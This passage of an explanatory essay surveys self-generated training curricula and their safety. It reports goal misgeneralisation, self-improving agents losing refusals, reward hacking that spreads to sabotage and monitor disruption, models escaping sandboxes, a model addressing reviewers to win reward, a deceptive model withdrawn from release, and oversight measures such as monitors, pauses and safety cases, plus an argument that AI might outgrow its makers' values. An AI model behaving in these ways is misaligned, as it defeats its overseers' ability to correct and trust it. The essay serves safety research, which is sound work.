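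Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra also needed about half as many actions per level as people did, on average. ARC Prize cautioned that such a score isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the real world.

The gap between the two scores shows how much they depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed the history when it grew long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. The model's weights were the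 same in both cases. AdA's results also depended on its memory.

These scores are weak evidence about self-generated curricula, because outsiders don't know what the models practised on. OpenAI publishes benchmark results, safety evaluations and some test settings, but not a breakdown of Astra's training tasks showing how many came from programs or other models, how the company chose them, or whether they included puzzle games. If they included many games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark would test new tasks of a familiar kind, and the result would be much weaker evidence of generality than if they didn't. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 is more informative because it gives the number and type of tasks, but it doesn't compare a changing curriculum with a fixed one.

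The comparison counts against the strongest version of Clune's proposal, at least for now, because human data has given models a breadth that generated environments haven't. The comparison is compatible with the combination that Hughes and colleagues favour, in which pretraining supplies knowledge of the world and generated tasks provide further practice.

### An experiment that would isolate the curriculum

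To find out what a curriculum contributes, researchers could borrow a design from psychology called a yoked control, in which one subject receives exactly what another subject's behaviour produced. They would train four groups of identical learners:

| Group | Training tasks | Doing better than the next group would show the value of |
|---|---|---|
| Live | A teacher chooses tasks for this learner as it improves | Adapting to the individual learner |
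| Copied | The tasks chosen for a live learner, in the same order | The order of the tasks |
| Shuffled | The same tasks in random order | The selection of tasks |
| Random | Solvable tasks drawn at random from the same space | – |

Every group would need the same total computation, including what the teacher uses, so in practice the random group would get more training. The researchers would choose tests outside the task space beforehand and repeat each condition several times. They would also run the experiment starting from both random weights and a pretrained model, to see how much the benefit depends on pretraining.

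Existing studies cover parts of this design. Kinetix compares the live and random groups, using tests within the task space. Cowsik and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the shuffled group. They collected about four million programs from 16 stages of a generator's training and trained new learners on this fixed collection. When the collection included programs from later stages, the new learners predicted text, images and audio better, even though the generator had written the programs for a different learner. Dineen and colleagues got a similar result when they trained new solvers on problems generated with vocabulary dropout.

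A good set of tasks can therefore help a learner that had no part in choosing it. Neither study trained a comparison learner on the same budget with tasks that adapted to it, so they don't show how much is lost when the tasks stop adapting. If the loss is small, developers could generate a curriculum once and reuse it for many models, and people could inspect the tasks before training begins.

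## Goals and behaviours that the curriculum teaches unintentionally

An agent can master its training tasks and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in mazes, and the cheese is always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to run to the corner gets the same reward as one that learns to find the cheese. In a new maze with the cheese somewhere else, the first mouse may take the shortest route to the corner and stay there. It can still navigate, but it doesn't pursue the intended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from the physics exploits in hide-and-seek, where agents were rewarded for behaviour that nobody wanted. Here the reward is correct, but both goals lead the mouse to the same place in every training maze.

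A teacher program could therefore help by choosing mazes that do show it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether regret-based teachers find such mazes.

### Why rare levels matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can still do badly on the right one. Suppose a share α of the training mazes are distinguishing, and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in a distinguishing maze and nothing in the others, so

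(best average return) − (corner-seeking mouse's average return) ≤ α

If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.001. In practice, training never finds the exact best policy. If it stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and the fraction α of mazes with the cheese away from the corner is no larger than ε, it may stop at the corner-seeking policy. The theorem proves only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

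Minimising worst-case regret rules out the corner-seeking policy. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy could take the best route to the cheese in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every maze, however rare the maze is in training. The corner-seeking mouse can't meet this standard, because a teacher could show it only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and its regret would stay high until it learned to go to the cheese.

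Like other minimax-regret guarantees, this one applies only within the task space, and it requires the reward to be correct even in rare levels. It is also weaker when the agent observes only part of the environment, because regret can then stagnate, as it did in the T-mazes.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

To see what happens in practice, the researchers built three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. They mixed ordinary and distinguishing levels in known proportions, trained agents on the mixture and tested them on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels domain randomisation needed before its agents learned the right goal:

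| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third environment, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, an agent does well by collecting every key it can. If it keeps doing this when there are ten keys and three chests, it wastes time on keys it will never use.

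Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels of the two cheese worlds they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. They had therefore learned to navigate but had learned the wrong goal.

The regret-based teachers were robust Prioritized Level Replay, which stores high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each used one of two regret scores. One estimated regret as the best return so far on a level minus the agent's current average return there. The other used the true best return instead of the best so far, which a program could calculate because the mazes were small.

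In the corner world, agents trained with every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomisation needed 10%. Agents trained using ACCEL with exact regret learned the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. The teachers picked distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have, so the agents got the practice they needed.

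The regret-based runs took about twice as long, because the program also had to score levels without training on them. But in the dish world, when distinguishing levels were very rare, domain randomisation was less robust even after 1.5 billion training steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The regret-based methods failed in some cases:

- With the estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the keys-and-chests world. An agent seldom does well by chance when there are only three chests, so the best return so far is too low and the estimate hides the regret in exactly the levels that matter.
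- Level replay can't store a distinguishing level that the generator never produces. In the main experiments ACCEL couldn't create one either, because its edits never moved the cheese to or from the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that moved it anywhere, ACCEL taught the right goal even from a generator that produced no distinguishing levels.
- Some trained mice had blind spots, meaning positions where they still failed to reach the cheese.

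The choice of signal also matters for safety. When the researchers tried score-minimising teachers in the corner world, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents failed even on ordinary mazes. The study didn't test learnability, but a teacher using it could skip many distinguishing mazes, because a mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate of zero in them, which makes their learnability zero. The estimated regret has the same flaw in any maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese.

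These experiments are good evidence that an automatic curriculum can make an agent safer, because they compare the methods on the same levels with the same number of training steps. But the researchers already knew what the wrong goal was and which levels would expose it. In a larger environment, people may not know whether the task space contains such levels.

### The "uh-oh moment"

The best-known warning about language models that write their own tasks comes from Absolute Zero. At training step 132, the version based on Llama-3.1-8B planned a puzzle around a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be very hard to predict, and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They reported several worrying passages from the Llama model and concluded that such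 systems still need human oversight.

The model's instructions make the passage look less sinister. The prompt described the exercise as an IQ test and required a program that demands "deep algorithmic reasoning", which a test subject would then try to solve. The proposer also earned more for puzzles that the solver usually failed. When the model wrote about outsmarting its readers, it may just have been restating its assignment in dramatic language.

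Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such passages appeared, or whether the untrained Llama model wrote similar ones when given the same prompt. The passage is therefore weak evidence that self-play gave the model a hostile goal. But it shows that a proposer can generate text nobody would have approved, in a process designed to run without human review.

### Safety before and after self-training

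Standard safety tests give a better measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on several self-improving systems before and after they improved themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise from self-improvement without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data.

The Absolute Zero, AgentGen and SEAgent systems changed their own weights by training on tasks they had generated. AgentGen builds environments and planning tasks, while SEAgent learns to use a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. SE-Agent and AFlow used tasks written or collected by people and did not change the weights. SE-Agent writes itself notes on strategy from its past attempts at software repair, and AFlow searches for a better sequence of model calls, such as writing three answers and combining them.

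| System | Source of tasks | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model | Weights | Fewer safe responses in all four models tested |
| AgentGen | The model | Weights | Fewer safe responses |
| SEAgent | The system | Weights | More unsafe intentions in most risk categories |
| SE-Agent | People | Notes | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| AFlow | People | Sequence of model calls | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

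The researchers also trained two models with Absolute Zero's method for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The models gradually became less safe, although the practice problems contained nothing openly harmful. Before training, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

These results look more like forgetting than learning a new goal. A reward for solving puzzles does nothing to preserve a model's refusals, so an update that improves its puzzle-solving can weaken them without lowering the reward. Absolute Zero is also a poor test of how well training preserves refusals, because it started from base models, which have had little training in refusing requests.

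An agent can learn something close to a wrong goal from records of past actions. In one set of 40 test cases, an agent read such records, along with the ratings each action had received, and then handled a new request. In one case, a medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the records. When a simulated customer-service agent collected its own experience over 100 rounds, its behaviour stayed safe until about round 60 and then suddenly got worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for giving an unreasonable customer a refund, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings.

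Shao and colleagues found only partial remedies. Extra safety training after self-play raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A similar instruction reduced the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety reminder in AFlow's combining step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

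### Self-generated tasks or reinforcement learning in general

The misevolution study doesn't show that self-generated tasks caused the decline in refusals. Refusals also fell sharply in SE-Agent and AFlow, which used tasks from people. The study also didn't compare the systems that wrote their own tasks with models trained in the same way on tasks from people.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, came closer to a fair test of refusals by starting from three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained each with Absolute Zero and with another method, EVOL-RL, for 500 steps. Refusal rates on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps. This confirms that the decline isn't limited to base models. But according to Liu and colleagues, EVOL-RL also uses self-generated problems, so the comparison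 can't separate the effect of the tasks' source from that of reinforcement learning.

Their remedy is to protect the parts of the network that produce refusals. They break the network's internal activity into features and find the ones that contribute most to refusing harmful requests, which make up less than 2% of the total. Training then maximises

(task objective) − λ × (change in the refusal features)

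where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a safety reward, with little loss of ability. They also prove that refusal rates can change only slightly if the penalised change stays small, although the result is useful only if the chosen features really control refusals.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of answers, can improve a model's reasoning without making it less safe. Absolute Zero also uses verifiable rewards, so the different results could come from the tasks its model writes for itself. They could equally come from differences in the models, the length of training or the safety tests.

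Research on agents that learn through memory doesn't settle the question either. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), for example, agents collect experience on harmless tasks from existing benchmarks before they face harmful instructions. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train copies of one model with the same algorithm and verifier, some on problems they write and others on human-written problems of similar type and difficulty, and measure refusals throughout.

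### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

A model can also learn bad behaviour because the verifier rewards it. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests can fail. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about such tricks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks used in Anthropic's model training. The model didn't write these tasks.

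The model learned to cheat on the tests used in its training, and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations improved its behaviour in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the model from associating cheating with being a bad actor.

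In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They used programming-competition problems, so these models didn't generate their own tasks either. The test system had three deliberate weaknesses. A program could exit early, return an object that compares as equal to any answer, or add a file that changes how the tests run.

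When the prompt described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew the tricks only from about 70,000 artificial documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The researchers then gave the Olmo models tests of wider misbehaviour. The table shows how often each gave a misaligned response, on average over all the tests and on two of them:

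| Model trained on documents | All tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The replication also included a control that the self-training studies lack, in which some models had identical reinforcement learning with the three weaknesses removed. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat than its control did, which suggests that the cheating mattered and not just the reinforcement learning. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its control also became somewhat more misaligned. The documents had made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning. The replication supports a link between cheating and wider misbehaviour, but Golechha and colleagues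 found the effect inconsistent across models and tests.

If the verifier in a self-generated curriculum has a loophole, a model could learn to exploit it and then misbehave in other settings too. Proposers already exploit their rewards by writing degenerate tasks. But the experiments on reward hacking used fixed sets of problems, so they don't show whether a model that exploits its own curriculum would misbehave elsewhere.

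Inoculation prompting was also less successful in the replication. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, including one that asked it to cheat and one that said cheating was acceptable. The model learned to cheat with all six. On the framing and monitoring tests, it misbehaved most after training with inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues call these results less clear than Anthropic's, and they trained only once with each version.

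*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training documents could prevent reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, as a prompt can. The model first trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then practised on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by exiting early or storing the expected answers. The documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour.

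## What humans still decide about what the learner learns

Prompts and training documents do not reliably prevent bad habits, but developers can also influence a learner that practises on generated tasks in other ways. They set the limits of the task space, instruct the generator, and choose the data gate and the verifier. They can also read the tasks, test the learner during training and stop the run. Each control prevents only some problems.

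### The task space and the generator's instructions

Limiting the task space is the most dependable control, as long as the limits hold. An agent that trains in Kinetix can't learn to write phishing emails, because the simulator contains no words. But an agent can still learn something unwanted within the limits. The hide-and-seek agents exploited faults in the simulated physics, and a simulated mouse can learn the wrong goal in a maze of only walls and cheese.

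For a language model that can use a computer, the task space includes everything the computer can reach. In 2026 Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises because a faulty setting had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Those incidents happened in tests, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a similar problem in training at OpenAI, where an agent reached a public chatbot while working on a task.

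OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sandboxes (isolated computing environments) restrict what each model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and another barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

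Instructions to the generator are a looser form of control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between what a designer wants, what the program rewards and what the resulting agent pursues. These can differ greatly. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who overeat and use birth control. The reward in ordinary machine learning usually describes the desired result, but in an open-ended search it is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to that result. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or divides up research funding.

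When language models write their own problems, people may have to read the results before they know which instructions to change, as in Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest testing whether a search can avoid dangerous results altogether. For example, a program would have to discover as many robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. This is difficult because the program must predict which behaviours would cause a crash.

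### The data gate and the verifier

A strict data gate can prevent collapse, as in Pu and colleagues' Python experiments, but tasks that pass it can still be useless or easy to cheat on. A better verifier removes some ways to cheat but can't prevent changes it doesn't measure, such as a model becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

Both controls also have to keep pace with the supply of tasks. At Anthropic, an automated system reviewed every reinforcement learning environment before and during training, and people examined the ones it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and returned them to training only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers wrongly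 dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many environments a model had written, but automatic generation would make such a backlog grow faster.

To study the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor any of several public models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

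The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that exploitable environments can make a model dangerous. However, Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few flawed ones would do among thousands of sound ones.

### Reading the tasks

People who read the tasks can notice faults that no automatic check covers, but there are usually too many tasks to read. At one minute each, reading the 8,000 questions from one round of R-Zero would take 133 hours. Reading the 3.4 million tasks that each final XLand agent played would take one person about 28 years of full-time work at the same rate.

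A sample will reveal common faults but may easily miss rare ones. If one task in 1,000 is faulty, the chance that 500 randomly chosen tasks include no faulty one is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of review, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to more capable or more expensive reviewers. Anthropic's system already worked roughly like this. Its weak point was the human reviewers in the top layer, who had too many cases and dismissed some correct warnings. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a model of human preferences to guide the search, so that each human judgement affects many tasks. The generator could then learn to exploit errors in that model, as SCOPE's challenger and solver exploited their judge.

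Even reading every problem wouldn't catch everything. In Shao and colleagues' Absolute Zero experiments, the models became less safe, although a person who read every problem might have approved all of the problems.

### Tests during training and the decision to stop

Developers can also test the learner directly. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments before continuing. This discarded three days of training, and would have discarded more if Anthropic had noticed the problem later.

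Tests can miss failures they weren't designed to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. In a later assessment of its own security incidents, Anthropic found that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. One type of monitor would also have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

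Other tests have worked. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems on both problems.

Stopping a run prevents further learning, but the weights still hold whatever the model has learned. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That speed helps little if nobody notices the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a rule that stops a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

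Self-generated training makes the damage from a faulty model harder to undo, because that model may already have written tasks or graded answers for other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for a way to trace all such uses. In R-Zero, the solver's votes become the answers for its next round of training, so a fault in round two could force the developers to discard every later round.

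### Why approval can go out of date

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems need continual checks because approval of what a system does today doesn't cover what it will do later. They start from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which depends on how well an observer can predict what the system will produce. A product can be a task, a program or a newly trained agent. Let loss(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

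- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with loss(t, T′) > loss(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, loss(t′, T) < loss(t, T).

Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Products seen so far | Error on product 30 | Error on product 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |

The error rises from left to right because product 40 is less like what the observer has seen. It falls from top to bottom because the observer has learned from ten more products.

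Sheth and colleagues then add harm. If h(A) is the harm that product A causes, the estimated risk is

risk(t, A) = expected value of h(A), given what the observer knows at time t

The observer approves a product if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Approval fails to carry over if an earlier product A′ is acceptable and a later product A* isn't:

risk(t, A′) ≤ ε, but risk(t, A*) > ε

A reviewer might read the first thousand programming problems a model writes, find that all of them are about sorting lists, and approve the model. If the model later writes problems about breaking into servers, that approval is no evidence that these are safe. Under the novelty condition, there will always be later problems that are harder to predict from what the reviewer knew when approving the model.

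However, the formula describes a milder failure than the argument requires. Both risks are estimates made at time t, so an observer who could calculate them would already know that the later product was too dangerous. A worse failure would be for the observer to estimate a low risk for a product that then caused serious harm. The formula omits this case, which novelty makes plausible because the observer predicts distant products badly.

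Sheth and colleagues illustrate the danger with reports about OpenClaw, a software agent. One copy was told to ask before acting, but lost that instruction when the program condensed the agent's memory. It began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another case, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own SOUL.md file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are individual reports about agents that don't meet the full definition of open-endedness, so they don't test the argument.

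### Novelty without harm

Novelty alone doesn't make a system dangerous. A program could compose harmless piano pieces forever, each new to its listeners. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment, which also depends on what people value. Their argument shows that an approval can expire, but not how soon or how likely this is.

The learnability condition also helps the reviewer. Someone who reviews the system again just before product 40 will predict that product better than someone who stopped watching after product 10. Regular reviews can therefore improve a reviewer's predictions in a way that a single approval can't. But learnability requires only that predictions improve as the reviewer sees more products, so even an up-to-date reviewer may predict the next one badly.

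A bounded task space also limits novelty, as it did for AdA. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing novelty once its agents can cross every possible terrain. This limit is more reassuring in a small maze than in a task space as large as AdA's. When a language model can write any program, the task space is too large for its bounds to offer much protection.

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward helps people predict what an agent will do. But most self-generated curricula also have a fixed reward. Absolute Zero's solver, for example, earns 1 for a correct answer however strange the puzzle is. The contrast in predictability still applies to these systems, mainly because their tasks keep changing.

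Another claim is that no open-ended system can maximise safety, speed and novelty together, because improving any two must make the third worse. Sheth and colleagues point to OpenClaw's public collection of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 skills while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This example shows that people can add features faster than they check them, but it doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese mazes, seeking out unusual levels improved safety but slowed training, which fits the claim about speed.

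Among other measures, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know is safe, and limiting how much each product may differ from the last. But a limit on each step doesn't limit the total change. ACCEL, for example, turned empty rooms into complex mazes by editing a few blocks at a time. Limiting the total distance from a fixed starting point would solve this, but it would also end novelty.

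Some researchers object that safety rules could make these systems less useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks rather than broad limits on creativity. Another objection is that open-ended methods improve safety by finding weaknesses in other models, and Sheth and colleagues accept this point.

### Whether people can predict and understand the results

Ecoffet and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads damaged the ecosystem and had no effect on the pest.

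They propose an experiment to measure how predictable such a process is. Researchers would run a system for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies ended up alike, designers could plan for the outcome. Cloos and colleagues' island study came close to this, and its Claude agents behaved so differently from one another that one agent's behavior would have been a poor predictor of the others'.

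Hughes and colleagues put more weight on human understanding. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended for human observers if its products become too complex for people to learn from. They conclude that keeping people informed is necessary for usefulness as well as safety. However, a system that no longer counts as open-ended could still produce powerful results that nobody understands.

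Their suggestions include automated explanations that improve as the products become more complex, systems designed to teach their observers, and systems that alert people to unexpected products that may be important. Go gives some grounds for optimism, because human players have improved their results against AlphaGo by studying its play. But judging a new scientific theory or a plan for an economy would be much harder than judging a game of Go, where the rules determine the winner.

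### Pauses and safety cases in 2026

After the security incidents in July 2026, Anthropic paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect escape attempts, designed so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier. The company told Axios that it had needed the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

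OpenAI also paused some of its work in August, saying that a significant number of its training and evaluation jobs would wait until it had moved them to more secure systems. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

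Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家 reports that a run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The managers work for the company doing the training, so their veto is not an independent check. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the measures would be enough, but thought that carrying them out fully would greatly improve on current practice.

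A self-generated curriculum would be difficult for this process because the tasks don't exist when the managers approve the run. Developers would have to base their argument on the limits of the generator, the measured error rate of the data gate and a schedule of tests, with prior agreement on which results would stop the run.

In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use and then to public release. The company also tests how reliably monitors can detect mistakes from a model's reasoning and actions.

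In December InfoCom reported a broader proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Practice on self-written problems mainly improves this kind of reasoning, so perplexity alone could miss much of what a model gains from it. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

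InfoCom adds that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

### A learner with moral standing

All these controls rest on the assumption that people are entitled to decide what a learner comes to know and want. That assumption would need a better justification if the learner's own interests mattered morally. None of the experiments with self-generated curricula tested whether a learner has such interests, so for now the dispute is about what people should do if a learner has them.

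Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that an AI with the same moral standing as a person should be free to explore values beyond those its makers might selfishly impose. They especially worry about an AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. Its makers couldn't use its cheerfulness to justify the sacrifice if they had built it to feel that way.

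Ecoffet and colleagues give an argument for taking this view seriously. People have used reason to question the desires evolution gave them, and much of what they value, such as justice and creativity, goes beyond having as many children as possible. By analogy, it might be good for an artificial agent to outgrow the incentives that produced it.

The same paper gives a reason for keeping control. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's abilities and its goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent agent could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips. An agent that explores values freely won't necessarily arrive at good ones. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may be more likely to do so if objective moral truths exist, because a rational agent might then discover them, but philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist.

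According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, so they want society to decide how far to let this go. Sheth and colleagues add that a constant stream of machine discoveries could leave people with less influence over science and society.

A learner could deserve moral consideration and still be dangerous. Human societies restrict what people may do without dictating everything they value, and developers could try something similar by limiting a learner's access to the outside world while letting it question its goals. But every reward they use in training will influence those goals.

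A learner still wouldn't be free if a program chose its tasks. The mouse that learned to run to the corner did so because the cheese was always there, not because it had reflected on its values.
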